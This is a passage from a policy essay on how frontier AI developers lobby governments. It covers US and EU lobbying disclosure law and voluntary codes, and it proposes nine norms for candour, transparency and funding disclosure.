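AI differs from tobacco in two relevant ways. Most governments want people to use AI, so their aims overlap with developers' aims much more than a health ministry's do with a cigarette company's. And scientists could study smokers without the industry's help, while outsiders cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer or a law gives them access. A general ban on hearing from developers would therefore deprive officials of much useful information, and in the United States it would also conflict with the constitutional right to petition the government.

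A narrower exclusion is easier to defend, in which governments could keep developers off the bodies that decide a rule but compel them to supply the facts. On some questions, such as how large a fine a developer should pay for hiding an incident, developers have nearly as complete a conflict of interest as tobacco companies do, and they have no special expertise to offer.

### A model just below the threshold

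Suppose a committee wants to require outside testing of every model trained with more than 5 × 10^26 operations, and it asks a developer whether that threshold is sensible. The developer thinks so, because the number is clear and easy to check. But it also knows that its next model, which nobody outside the company has seen, took 4.8 × 10^26 operations to train. In internal tests, this model is as good at hacking as larger ones. Outside testing would delay its release by two months.

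| Position | Volunteer the fact? | Argue for the threshold? | Take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit within the rules | Only if silence would make its answer misleading | Yes | Yes |
| Political CSR | Yes, in public | Only with reasons that everyone affected could accept | Yes, as one of those who decide |
| Deliberative lobbying | Yes | Yes, if it declares its interest | Yes, on the record |
| Market failures approach | Yes | Not if the threshold leaves outsiders exposed to a serious risk | Yes |
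| Exclusion | It must supply the fact if the government demands it | No | No |

All five positions forbid the developer to tell the committee that it has no model near the threshold. This agreement is of limited use, because the developer could get the same result by giving its honest opinion and saying nothing more.

In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a central antifraud rule in securities law covers half-truths but not pure silence. A manager who follows Friedman might apply the same standard to the committee and say nothing about the new model. But the committee asked an expert whether a line was in the right place, and anyone who asks that will assume the expert has mentioned any important case near the line. A bare "yes" is therefore close to a half-truth, and Friedman's own ban on deception arguably rules it out.

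The other theories give more direct reasons to volunteer the fact. Bauer's standard for responsible lobbying requires balanced information, which rules out selective information even when it is accurate. Heath lists a duty to reduce information asymmetries, mainly in market dealings, but a legislature can hardly correct a market failure that a company is hiding from it. Heath's ban on gaming the rules would also apply if the developer had heard about the bill early and cut its training run short to stay under the threshold.

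Political CSR could require a developer to reveal commercially sensitive information. Everyone affected would need to know about the model to discuss the threshold, so competitors would learn its size and roughly when to expect it. Under deliberative lobbying, the developer could publicly disclose its commercial interest in where the threshold falls and tell the committee the model's size in confidence. California's law already provides a confidential channel for some safety information.

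The theories differ more over advocacy. After disclosing the model, a deliberative lobbyist could still defend the threshold by arguing that a rule based on computing power is hard to dispute. Heath would probably expect the developer to admit that the threshold misses at least one model the committee would want to test. Hussain and Moriarty's consultant would explain what the threshold does and doesn't cover, and leave the recommendation to others.

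Supporters of exclusion would say that the committee should have required every developer to report the size and test results of each model it had trained or was training, and then chosen the threshold itself. This is good advice even for people who reject exclusion, because it doesn't rely on anyone volunteering information. But to know which test results to demand, the committee may need someone who has worked at a developer.

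The developer should volunteer the fact. Telling the committee may delay the developer by two months, but silence would leave the committee with a rule that misses one of the models it was written for. If the committee knew, it could lower the threshold to 4 × 10^26, add a test for hacking ability, or keep the threshold knowing that it misses this model.

### Rare knowledge and catastrophic harm

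When many people know about a danger, one person's silence does little damage because someone else will probably speak. A developer that alone knows about its model's hacking ability cannot count on anyone else to warn the committee, so it has a stronger duty to speak than a company whose products any laboratory can buy and test.

The size of the possible harm also strengthens the duty. If disclosure costs the developer $50 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster, the expected benefit is $100 million, or twice the cost.

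These two features are also reasons for restraint. If nobody else knows the facts, nobody can correct the developer's mistakes or notice its bias, and officials will tend to give its opinions more weight than they deserve. The stakes make this worse, because a badly designed rule could also lead to catastrophe, perhaps before legislators can fix it. The calculation above also depends on a probability the developer chose. By choosing a larger one, it could justify exaggerating a test result, funding a campaign against a legislator, or almost anything else.

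The duty to speak and the duty to hold back can both be stronger at once because they mostly apply to different things. The first covers facts that officials need and cannot get elsewhere, especially facts that count against the developer. The second covers recommendations, draft clauses and political pressure, where a developer's knowledge gives it less of an advantage because engineering expertise cannot determine how much risk the public should accept.

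Facts and recommendations can't always be kept apart. A developer that says a test takes six weeks is stating a fact, but it may have chosen that fact to persuade the committee to drop the test. Even a developer that otherwise holds back should speak up if it believes a bill will get people killed, and it should hand over its evidence, including whatever points the other way. It can then answer questions for as long as the committee has them, without paying to defeat members who remain unconvinced.

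## What lobbying laws and voluntary codes already require

The law requires very little of what these theories prescribe. A developer in the United States may lobby for almost anything, and its main legal duty is to report the lobbying. The EU also regulates the officials whom lobbyists meet. Voluntary codes set higher standards than US or EU law, but companies can ignore them without penalty.

### What US law protects and forbids

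The First Amendment protects the right of people and companies to petition the government. The Erb Institute's *Corporate Political Responsibility in a Captured Economy* gives this as one reason nobody can simply exclude companies from legislation and rulemaking. Requiring them to disclose their lobbying is easier to defend. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made paid lobbyists register, because legislators need to know who is paying to pressure them.

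The right to petition also limits antitrust law. In the 1950s, railroads hired a public relations firm to turn Pennsylvania against the trucking industry, partly through groups that only looked independent. The truckers sued. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from jointly seeking a law, even if they want to ruin a rival and deceive the public. *Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. Large coal companies and the miners' union had allegedly raised their rivals' costs by asking the Labor Secretary for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford.

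Under this Noerr-Pennington doctrine, OpenAI and Google could jointly ask Congress for a licensing law purely to shut out start-ups, and the start-ups could not sue them under antitrust law for asking. But the doctrine has limits that matter for AI:

- It does not protect a "sham", in which a company uses the process itself as a weapon, for example by filing baseless lawsuits to exhaust a competitor.
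- It may not protect private standard-setting. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting with new members, who narrowly voted down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to protect them, although many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law.
- It may not protect lies to an agency. The oil company Unocal told California's air regulator that its research on cleaner petrol was not proprietary, while seeking patents on it. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission ruled that the doctrine does not always cover deliberate misrepresentation. Unocal settled the next year and agreed to stop enforcing the patents.

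The doctrine gives limited help to the developers whose subscribers sued in September 2026 over an alleged pact to slow down. The developers may jointly ask Congress for an exemption or a limit on the pace of development, but a private agreement to slow down is not a petition, so the doctrine doesn't protect it. *Pennington* also lets a judge admit lobbying as evidence of companies' purpose, so Amodei's request for a waiver could count against them.

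Other laws punish some kinds of lying. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime. In Congress, the same statute applies only to administrative matters and formal investigations or reviews, so a lobbyist who lies to a Senate aide about how a bill would work probably isn't covered. California's SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

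None of these laws creates a general duty to volunteer facts. A developer with an unreleased model just below a proposed threshold could legally decline to comment on the threshold.

### What US lobbying reports leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires reports on federal lobbying. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains who must file them. Someone counts as a lobbyist if an employer or client pays them to make more than one contact with a covered official, and if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time for that employer or client over any three months. A company that employs a lobbyist must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500.

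Every quarter, the company reports roughly how much it spent on lobbying, the issues and bills it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and its lobbyists' names. It must also list any senior government posts that a new lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. It reports political contributions separately, twice a year.

The guidance calls for more than a bill number, because the public should be able to tell which provisions interested the client. But the company does not have to say whether it supported or opposed those provisions. A developer that spent three months trying to strengthen the FRONTIER Act's testing rules could file the same report as one that spent three months trying to delete them. The reports also omit the names of the officials contacted and any text the lobbyists gave them.

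Anthropic's leaked federal draft bill shows how much the disclosure rules leave out. In its report for the last quarter of 2026, due on 20 January 2027, the company must name the subject and the chambers, but it need not include the draft or identify the offices that received it. Amodei says some offices had asked for the text. If so, sending it to them may not count as a lobbying contact, because the Act exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information. Work on the draft would still count as lobbying activity if it supported other contacts.

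Several other kinds of influence are missing too:

- **Talks with career officials.** The Act covers political appointees, White House staff and senior military officers, but few career civil servants. A Google engineer could spend a month explaining model tests to career staff at CAISI, the government's AI testing office, without making one lobbying contact.
- **Executives.** A chief executive who spends less than 20% of their time on lobbying is not a lobbyist. The company must count the cost of the trip to Washington, but it does not have to report the executive's name.
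- **Public campaigns.** If a company buys advertisements that urge people to call their senators, the cost of planning the campaign may count, but the advertising fees do not.
- **Trade associations.** An association does not have to name members that only pay dues and have no active role in directing its lobbying.

Federal reports also omit most lobbying of state governments, although states have produced most of the AI laws so far. Each state has its own reporting rules. Colorado requires lobbyists to state whether they support or oppose a bill. Congress could require the same in federal reports but has chosen not to.

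Companies can calculate the lobbying totals in their federal disclosures using definitions from tax law, which also count state lobbying and public campaigns. Two developers that each report $1 million may therefore have spent quite different amounts on federal lobbying.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), auditors examined 101 quarterly reports and interviewed the lobbyists who filed them. They estimated that lobbyists could document the income or spending in 94% of all reports. But about 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' past government jobs, which someone would need to know to study how people move between government and lobbying.

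These figures cover only lobbyists who filed. The law does not require GAO to find people who should have registered and didn't, or to check whether the reports include all lobbying. The US attorney's office in Washington enforces the law. In early 2026, it had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work. It had received 12,391 referrals for missing reports over ten filing years, and lobbyists had since filed in about 46% of those cases. The office told the auditors that its resources were adequate.

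### What the EU requires

A company that wants to meet senior EU officials must sign up to the Transparency Register and declare its lobbying budget and the EU laws it is trying to influence. European Commission (2024) rules require all Commission staff with management functions to disclose their meetings. According to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026), more than 1,400 Commission officials may now meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and must disclose the meetings and publish the minutes. Members of the European Parliament must also disclose their meetings, but they may meet unregistered groups.

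Outsiders learn much more from this than from an American report. They can see which official Meta met, and the minutes may record what the company asked for. They can also see which organisations get the most meetings. Just 500 organisations account for 47% of the meetings published since the current term began in 2024.

The system is weaker at checking what companies declare. Transparency International EU (2026) counts more than 17,000 registrants and the equivalent of ten full-time staff to verify them, or about 1,700 registrants each. Their secretariat also handles complaints under the register's code of conduct (EU Transparency Register). The code bars registrants from trying to obtain decisions dishonestly, but ten people can't investigate many suspected breaches. Rules also differ between institutions. Member states may choose whether to adopt similar rules for their diplomats in Brussels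 (Secretariat of the Transparency Register, 2025), and those diplomats negotiate every AI law that passes through the Council.

Invitation-only workshops, such as the "reality checks" before the Digital Omnibus, are another gap. The Commission is rewriting its consultation rules after the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how it had prepared earlier proposals. In *By invitation only*, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the planned rules set no requirements for transparency, balance or registration at such events, and would let a single commissioner decide when to skip consultation. They work for Transparency International, which campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check the plan for the omissions they describe.

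A separate proposed EU directive will do little about lobbying by AI companies. It would require people who lobby on behalf of non-EU governments to register, but it would not cover an American developer lobbying for itself. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament come next, as The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports.

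### Three voluntary standards

The law sets few rules for how a company should behave in a meeting, so several groups have written their own standards. Zinnbauer (2022), in *Corporate Political Responsibility*, hopes such standards will bring in new enforcers, including investors, ratings firms and financial regulators, because the traditional system has persistent loopholes and only a small group of campaigners monitors it.

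The Responsible Lobbying Framework, which two consultants at the firm Carnstone wrote in 2020, has five principles:

1. Legitimacy: lobbying should be consistent with the public interest and respect independent science.
2. Transparency: the organisation publishes whom it lobbied, the outcomes it sought, what it spent and the materials it shared, apart from commercially sensitive ones.
3. Consistency: its lobbying matches its stated values and public positions.
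4. Accountability: its board oversees the lobbying, auditors check it, and staff can report breaches anonymously.
5. Opportunity: it does not spend so much that it crowds out other interests.

The framework is meant to judge how an organisation lobbies, not whether its cause is good, so a safety charity must meet the same standard as Meta. This is sensible for people who disagree about AI, but the first principle doesn't quite fit the approach, because nobody can tell whether lobbying serves the public interest without judging its aim. In practice, an organisation has to present a public interest case for its position, and any competent lobbyist can write one.

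Unlike the framework, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) is addressed to governments. It revises a 2010 version, is not legally binding, and only "encourages" companies to follow it. Its most useful idea is a public "footprint" for each decision, recording who tried to influence it, what they submitted, and what officials did to include other people. Such a record for SB 53 would show who asked legislators to remove the audit requirement. The OECD also wants governments to protect people who scrutinise lobbying against abusive lawsuits.

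In the United States, the best-known code for companies is the *Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2022), from the University of Michigan's Erb Institute. Under the principles, a company should first establish that it has an "authentic basis" for getting involved in an issue. It has one if it helped cause the issue, if the issue affects its business or commitments, or if the issue threatens systems that society depends on and the company can help. A frontier developer meets all three conditions for almost any AI bill, so the test would rarely keep it out of a debate.

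The table compares what the three standards say on five subjects.

| Subject | Responsible Lobbying Framework | OECD | Erb Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Be open and truthful; respect peer-reviewed science | Officials should learn to spot biased or false evidence | Act in good faith; give legislators timely, accurate information |
| Consistency | Lobbying must match values and public positions | Governments should ensure it matches companies' commitments | Strive to match purpose, values and stated goals |
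| Trade associations | Disclose memberships and spending; leave if a conflict persists | Require companies to disclose memberships | Disclose spending; address conflicts |
| Funded third parties | Disclose lobbying by the think tanks and charities a company supports | Require disclosure of funding given for lobbying | Disclose spending; address conflicts |
| Hiring | Adopt policies on former officials and secondments | Set cooling-off periods; manage risks from people entering regulators | Nothing |

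The Good Lobby (2024), a group that scores such standards, credits the Erb Principles for covering influence through third parties. All three standards address such influence better than US law. For example, a developer that followed the framework would have to disclose that it funded a think tank that had commented on the same rule.

The voluntary codes are weaker on candour. Asking companies to respect peer-reviewed science is useful on smoking or air pollution, where independent studies exist, but it helps little when the only evidence is a developer's own test of an unreleased model. The Erb Principles come closest to requiring the company to share such evidence, because they ask for information that supports "fully informed" policymaking, but they do not say that a company must volunteer a fact that hurts its case.

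The Erb Principles have few supporters. They launched in March 2023 (Erb Institute, *How Can Companies Use Their Political Influence Responsibly?*, 2023). *Corporate Political Activity Decision-Making Framework* (Morrison, 2023) lists the first companies to back them as Aspen Skiing, IBM, and the North American arms of Danone, DSM and Pirelli. IBM makes AI models, but none of the leading frontier developers was on the list.

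### Whether such codes change conduct

The best available evidence concerns what companies say about their lobbying. In *Mixing business with politics*, Favotto and Kollman studied the social responsibility reports of the 50 largest companies in each of Germany, Britain and the United States. They read reports from the late 1990s, 2005–2006 and 2012–2013, looking for mentions of lobbying on climate, the environment, labour and human rights, tax, and the rules for the company's own industry. In 2015 they also interviewed 25 managers responsible for social responsibility programmes.

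In the first period, only 2 of the 34 companies that published a report mentioned their lobbying practices. By 2013, almost 90% of the 150 companies published a report, and 42% of those reports covered lobbying. The companies that covered lobbying disclosed their position on an average of only 0.75 of the five subjects, up from 0.60 in 2006. They were most open about lobbying on their own industry's rules and least open about lobbying on labour and human rights. They almost never disclosed a position when trying to block a law. Favotto and Kollman call most of this transparency "largely ceremonial".

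The interviews help explain why. In most companies, the people who wrote the responsibility report had only loose contact with the lobbyists, and two managers had almost none. One manager whose company supported some climate policies said that "nobody can expect us to trash our business". Very few of those interviewed wanted more openness about lobbying.

The study offers some evidence that voluntary codes can increase disclosure. Lobbying disclosure rose most after 2006, when the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used voluntary standard, made lobbying a core subject. The American companies' reports had shown no similar rise after the US introduced a mandatory register in the 1990s. But the financial crisis also made the public angrier about corporate influence in the years after 2006, and the study had no comparison group to separate the two possible causes.

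The study also ends in 2013, before any of the three standards in the table existed in its current form. It measured what companies published, so it cannot show whether they lobbied differently, and it did not examine lobbying through trade associations.

Bauer asked EU lobbyists about their conduct more directly, but relied on their own flattering accounts. Those who rated themselves as more responsible also reported a better corporate reputation, which proves little because the same people supplied both answers. A company's stated commitment to social responsibility was only weakly linked to the other signs of responsible lobbying, so a developer's published values may be a poor guide to how it lobbies.

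The two studies suggest that outside pressure can get companies to publish more, though usually not the positions that would embarrass them. Neither study shows that signing a code makes a company lobby more honestly.

### What the developers publish

Google's public policy page lists the trade associations and other groups to which its US policy team gives the most, but not how much each one gets. The company also discloses donations by its employee-funded political committee and publishes many of its formal comments to governments.

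Meta discloses its political donations and has published a list of the groups it supports. Neither disclosure would have revealed Zuckerberg's role in drafting the White House accord. Shareholders at Meta and Google's parent have asked for fuller lobbying reports, but the founders control most of the votes and the proposals have failed.

OpenAI publishes policy proposals and some letters, including the one to Governor Newsom about SB 53, but it did not publish its 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act. A complete list of the company's donations would not include the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future, which was personal and appears in federal election records.

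Anthropic explains its positions on specific bills more fully than most of its competitors. It published its views on both California bills and announced its first donation to Public First Action on its website, but it did not publish its federal draft bill. Amodei's idea of publishing the text of serious bills would be a good rule if it also covered drafts the company does not consider serious.

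Independent ratings do not fill these gaps. The CPA-Zicklin Index, an annual rating by the Center for Political Accountability and the University of Pennsylvania, covers large listed companies in the United States, so it includes Google's parent company and Meta but has left out OpenAI and Anthropic. It scores how companies disclose and oversee election spending, not what they lobby for.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Engagement with safety legislation is one of more than 30 indicators. No company scored above a C+ overall in the December 2025 edition. The experts who assign the grades rely on public information and companies' survey answers, so a draft bill that never leaked would not affect a developer's grade.

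## Proposed norms for how AI companies engage in policy

General lobbying codes barely cover unreleased models, private test results or draft bills that never reach the public. The nine more specific norms proposed here could fill most of these gaps. No frontier developer has adopted the full set, and reasonable people would dispute several of them. Some adapt older standards, such as Carnstone's *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020), whose five principles have the same names as those in Transparency International's *Responsible Lobbying Guide* (2018).

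Under the proposal, a frontier developer should:

1. volunteer material facts that cut against its position;
2. mark which of its claims others can check, and let officials or independent experts check them;
3. publish its position letters, draft text and requested amendments within ten days;
4. say the same thing in private, in public and through trade groups;
5. state its commercial stake, including the effects on its rivals;
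6. disclose its funding of groups that speak on AI policy;
7. observe cooling-off periods, and hold no job talks with officials who handle its affairs;
8. not spend on elections to punish lawmakers for AI bills;
9. support public expertise without controlling it.

### Facts and tests

Developers have to volunteer material facts because officials can only ask for facts they suspect exist. A committee that has never heard of a model just below its proposed threshold, for example, has no reason to ask about it. The definition of a material fact can be adapted from securities law, where it is one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In policy, it would be a fact that a reasonable official would probably want to know before deciding.

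A developer would breach this norm by leaving out a material fact that its policy staff knew, or could have learned by asking the team that did the work. If the norm covered only what policy staff knew, a company could avoid a breach by keeping them uninformed. The developer should also say what it hasn't tested, because a company with no bad results may not have looked for them.

Some facts are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting a model to help design a pathogen. A company should give these to the government through a secure channel and say publicly that it has withheld something and roughly what kind of thing it is. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes a similar exception for safety frameworks, which developers would publish subject to "reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information".

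The ethical case for volunteering such facts is the strongest of the nine, since even Friedman's ban on deception supports it when silence would mislead. But there is little evidence that a norm would change anything. Omissions are rarely detected, so a company could promise candour and withhold facts for years without being caught.

Even complete advice usually mixes measurements with opinions. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They offered real expertise, "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals". A developer could make its advice easier to sort by labelling each important claim as already public, checkable, or the company's own judgement. For example, it could label "This test took 41 days for our last model" as checkable and "a shorter test would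 miss too much" as a judgement.

A company would breach this norm if it refused a reasonable request to check a claim, or presented a measurement as a judgement so that nobody would ask to check it. Anthropic would have breached it when it refused to show Liam Byrne's committee the full METR report and offered neither a reading room nor a briefing. The company could still insist on a secure room instead of providing a copy, turn away experts who work for a competitor, and ask officials to pick the few claims that matter most. This norm is better supported by evidence than the duty to volunteer facts, because the German banks showed what can happen when a regulator relies on numbers it can't easily check.

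### What the company asks for

The public learned who had drafted the White House accord only after the signing, and read Anthropic's federal draft only because someone leaked it. Under the third norm, a company would post any such text within ten days of sending it, or before a vote or signing if that came sooner. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the last edit of Anthropic's draft to 29 September, and *Politico* published the draft on 16 October. If Anthropic had sent it out on 29 September, the norm would have required the company to post it by 9 October, a week before *Politico* published it.

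Carnstone accepts annual publication of such materials, but a bill may become law before they are published. A ten-day rule would need to cover wording that a company dictates by telephone or sends through a law firm. It would also need to cover drafts the company doesn't consider serious, because the office that receives one can still paste it into a bill. The main exception is for a legislator who wants help before announcing a bill. The company could withhold the legislator's name until the bill was public, but it would still have to publish the text.

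Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 shows that a company can publish its requests and still get several of them accepted. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry's influence. One, at a European think tank, expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly, while another thought existing US disclosure laws worked well. There is good support for publishing requests so that critics can respond in time, but little for the idea that doing so reduces a company's power.

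A published letter is also less useful if the company's trade association is lobbying for something else. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally oppose any rules for general-purpose AI. Large companies may have more say in an association's positions, and officials may take those positions for a consensus. One interviewee called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence".

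Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) reports that Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two groups with ties to Google DeepMind, opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025. Those ties alone do not show what Google DeepMind thought of the bill. The fourth norm would require a developer to state its own position whenever an association it funds lobbies on a frontier AI bill, and to disclose publicly any conflict between the two positions. The developer would not have to leave an association over one disagreement.

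Companies need some room to negotiate, so a developer could keep the compromise it would accept private, as long as it didn't argue for the opposite of its public position. It could also change its mind openly, as Altman did on licensing. The voluntary codes widely support consistency between public and private positions, but outsiders can check only the public ones.

The fifth norm is that a company should disclose what it stands to gain or lose from the rules it proposes. Rijo reports that Anthropic's draft set a computing threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million. Under this norm, Anthropic would have disclosed what the bill would cost it and which competitors fell above and below those thresholds. EconoTimes reports that David Sacks has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies more, and officials could have used the disclosure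 to test that argument.

The company would have to report every effect that its own analysts had estimated, not just say that it "has an interest in AI policy." It could give ranges instead of exact figures, and it wouldn't have to guess at competitors' private costs.

Officials can correct for a company's commercial bias only if they know about it, but disclosure may not be enough. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosing a commercial stake is therefore safest when somebody can check the company's claims.

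### Money, jobs and public experts

The sixth norm would require a developer to disclose, within 30 days, any grant to a group that speaks on AI policy, so that officials don't mistake the developer and the group for two independent interests. Free computing power would count as a grant, and so would money for government staff, since some government posts depend on outside funding that companies sometimes provide. The former staffer who spoke to Wei and colleagues said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the strictest forms of regulation less likely. That may be because the experts know which rules won't work, but the public should still know who pays them.

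A contract that stops the recipient from naming its funder, as the early agreement between OpenAI and Epoch AI did, would clearly breach this norm. Exceptions could cover very small gifts and groups that would face persecution abroad if their funding became known. The evidence for the norm is fairly good, because the study of corporate foundations found that grants preceded recipients' comments that resembled the donor's. Complying would also take little effort, since a company already knows whom it pays.

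The seventh norm is about hiring. Patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them, so a company that regulators hope to join may get lenient treatment without asking for it. AALEP's *Principles of Responsible Public Policy Advocacy* say that advocates should not offer officials jobs to influence them. That rule depends too much on intent, because a recruiter can always say that the official was the best candidate. A simpler rule would bar a company from discussing jobs with any official who is handling its affairs, even if the official raises the subject.

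US law already makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on particular matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. The proposed norm would also put a duty on the company, and would cover congressional staff as well. Anyone who took such a job would not contact their former office for a year, and would not coach colleagues on how to approach it.

The norm needs an exception for small testing offices, where nearly all staff work with every developer. A tester at CAISI, the US testing office, could move to other work for three months and then start job talks. Support for the norm is moderate, because the study of SEC lawyers mostly found the opposite of the pattern at the patent office, and too strict a rule would deprive the government of experts it needs.

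The eighth norm is the most contested. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for example, spent $10 million in 2024 to oppose Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to Fortune (2025). Such campaigns can deter people who were never targets. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose others, according to an expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues. Many elected officials reportedly took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

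A developer would breach the norm if, because of an AI bill, it gave money or staff time to a campaign against a lawmaker or funded the lawmaker's opponent. The best evidence of that motive would be what the organisers said when they chose the target. A company could still buy advertisements attacking the bill, because these give voters an argument they can judge. It could also help a lawmaker under attack, although large sums raise the separate problem of donors drowning out voters. Carnstone's advice to avoid political donations altogether is simpler and stricter.

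OpenAI has partly done this. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and will be open about any change. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told CNN that OpenAI also avoids donating to political nonprofits because it wants to control its political spending, KION reports. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are major donors to Leading the Future, and they also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says their involvement with Leading the Future is personal and that the company does not direct the group.

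Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes the company's account of that separation. A spokesperson acknowledged that Lehane was consulted when the super PAC was starting up, but said he had no current involvement. Lehane told *Wired* that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". Under the proposed norm, a policy chief's help would count as the company's if its purpose was to target lawmakers for their bills.

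This norm is harder to apply to executives' own money because California law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. Executives would have to accept the norm for themselves. The evidence that punitive campaigns deter legislators is also weak, so the case for the norm rests mainly on the principle that lawmakers should be free to propose a law without a company punishing them as a warning to others.

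Governments with more expertise of their own would depend less on companies' goodwill. Under the ninth norm, developers should therefore provide money, computing power and access to models without choosing the staff, the research questions or the conclusions. They should also support public budgets for testing offices, even those whose findings might embarrass them. Developers would breach the norm if they held a veto over publication or quietly lobbied to cut a testing office's budget. They could still briefly review work for dangerous details before publication.

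An example from air pollution suggests this can work. The US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980, but neither side controls its research. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of a disputed Harvard study that linked fine particles to earlier deaths. It largely confirmed the result, although industry critics had hoped it would not. One success doesn't prove that every such body will stay independent. The goal has broad support, however. Wei and colleagues call for technical expertise and independent funding, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that good rules on evidence can draw on industry's expertise while protecting consumers.

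### Objections

The free speech objection to these norms matters when a government wants to make them compulsory. A company that adopts them voluntarily gives up none of its legal rights, and most of the norms would lead it to say more. US courts have accepted that lobbyists must disclose who pays them, and the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for election spending even in *Citizens United*. But in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the rule covered far more donors than the state needed to know about. A law on funding disclosure would therefore have to be narrow, perhaps covering only grants to groups that lobby on AI. A law against punitive election spending would almost certainly be struck down, so that norm has to remain voluntary.

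**Duties to shareholders.** US courts rarely overrule directors who make an honest and informed business decision, and directors can reasonably decide that credibility with policymakers in Washington matters more than winning a single favorable clause. Anthropic and OpenAI also operate as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh investors' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The law therefore allows these norms, but a developer that follows them and reveals an awkward fact may lose an exemption worth $100 million. KION reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public in 2026. If they adopted the norms before such a sale, investors would know about them before buying shares.

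**Trade secrets.** Legislators usually need to know a result but not the method behind it. A committee can learn that a model is as good at hacking as its larger predecessors without learning how the developer trained it. Where the secret itself matters, the developer has good reason to give the details to a federal agency such as CAISI, which could then tell the committee what they show. Federal agency employees can go to prison for leaking trade secrets, while the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over anything they say in Congress, including a secret they read aloud.

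**Less scrupulous rivals.** A candid developer may lose arguments to competitors that aren't candid. Officials may come to trust it more, but the benefit is limited because lobbyists work mostly with legislators who already agree with them and have little reason to check their claims. Candour can also attract criticism that silence would have avoided. Amodei's December post about his role in drafting state laws and phoning a governor had nearly 1.9 million views, according to 凤凰网, and many of the replies attacked him for doing these things.

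The objection is partly right, and it is a reason to get competitors to join. It doesn't excuse a developer that misleads a committee in the meantime, because the people a bad rule would endanger did not agree to bear the harms of competition among AI companies. Antitrust law should not be much of an obstacle, since an agreement to publish letters to Congress, unlike a pact to slow down, wouldn't raise prices or delay products. Companies should get legal advice before making a joint promise about hiring, because competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to limit whom they recruit.

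A developer could follow all nine norms and still employ a hundred lobbyists, and officials would then hear far more from it than from anyone it might harm. Its good conduct might even make this excessive influence seem acceptable.

This is the most serious objection, because the norms limit how a company uses its influence but barely limit how much influence it has. Carnstone's principle against crowding out other interests does address the amount of influence, but no one has worked out how much is too much. The norms would do harm if companies used them as an argument against stricter lobbying laws or public funding for independent experts. A developer that follows the norms should support both.

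### Who has to act

The norms differ in how far one company can get without anyone else's help.

| Who must act | Norms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company alone | Mark claims and allow checks; publish texts; stay consistent; state its stake; disclose funding | The company controls the information, and the cost is usually modest |
| Competitors too | Volunteer damaging facts; avoid punitive election spending | A company that acts alone may lose to competitors that don't |
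| Lawmakers | Enforce cooling-off periods; pay for public expertise | Officials need rules of their own, and only legislatures can fund agencies |

Volunteering facts belongs in the second row because competition will erode the practice unless other developers adopt it, but a developer should start without waiting for them. A truce on election spending, by contrast, would need both sides, because a company that believes its opponents will spend $8 million against every sponsor of a safety bill may feel it has to respond. A company could refuse on its own to discuss jobs with officials who handle its affairs, but an official who wants to leave could talk to a competitor whose affairs they also handle.

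Laws would also strengthen the norms in the first row. If Congress required lobbying reports to include draft text and the company's position on each bill, the developers that published least would lose their advantage.

### Who could monitor the norms

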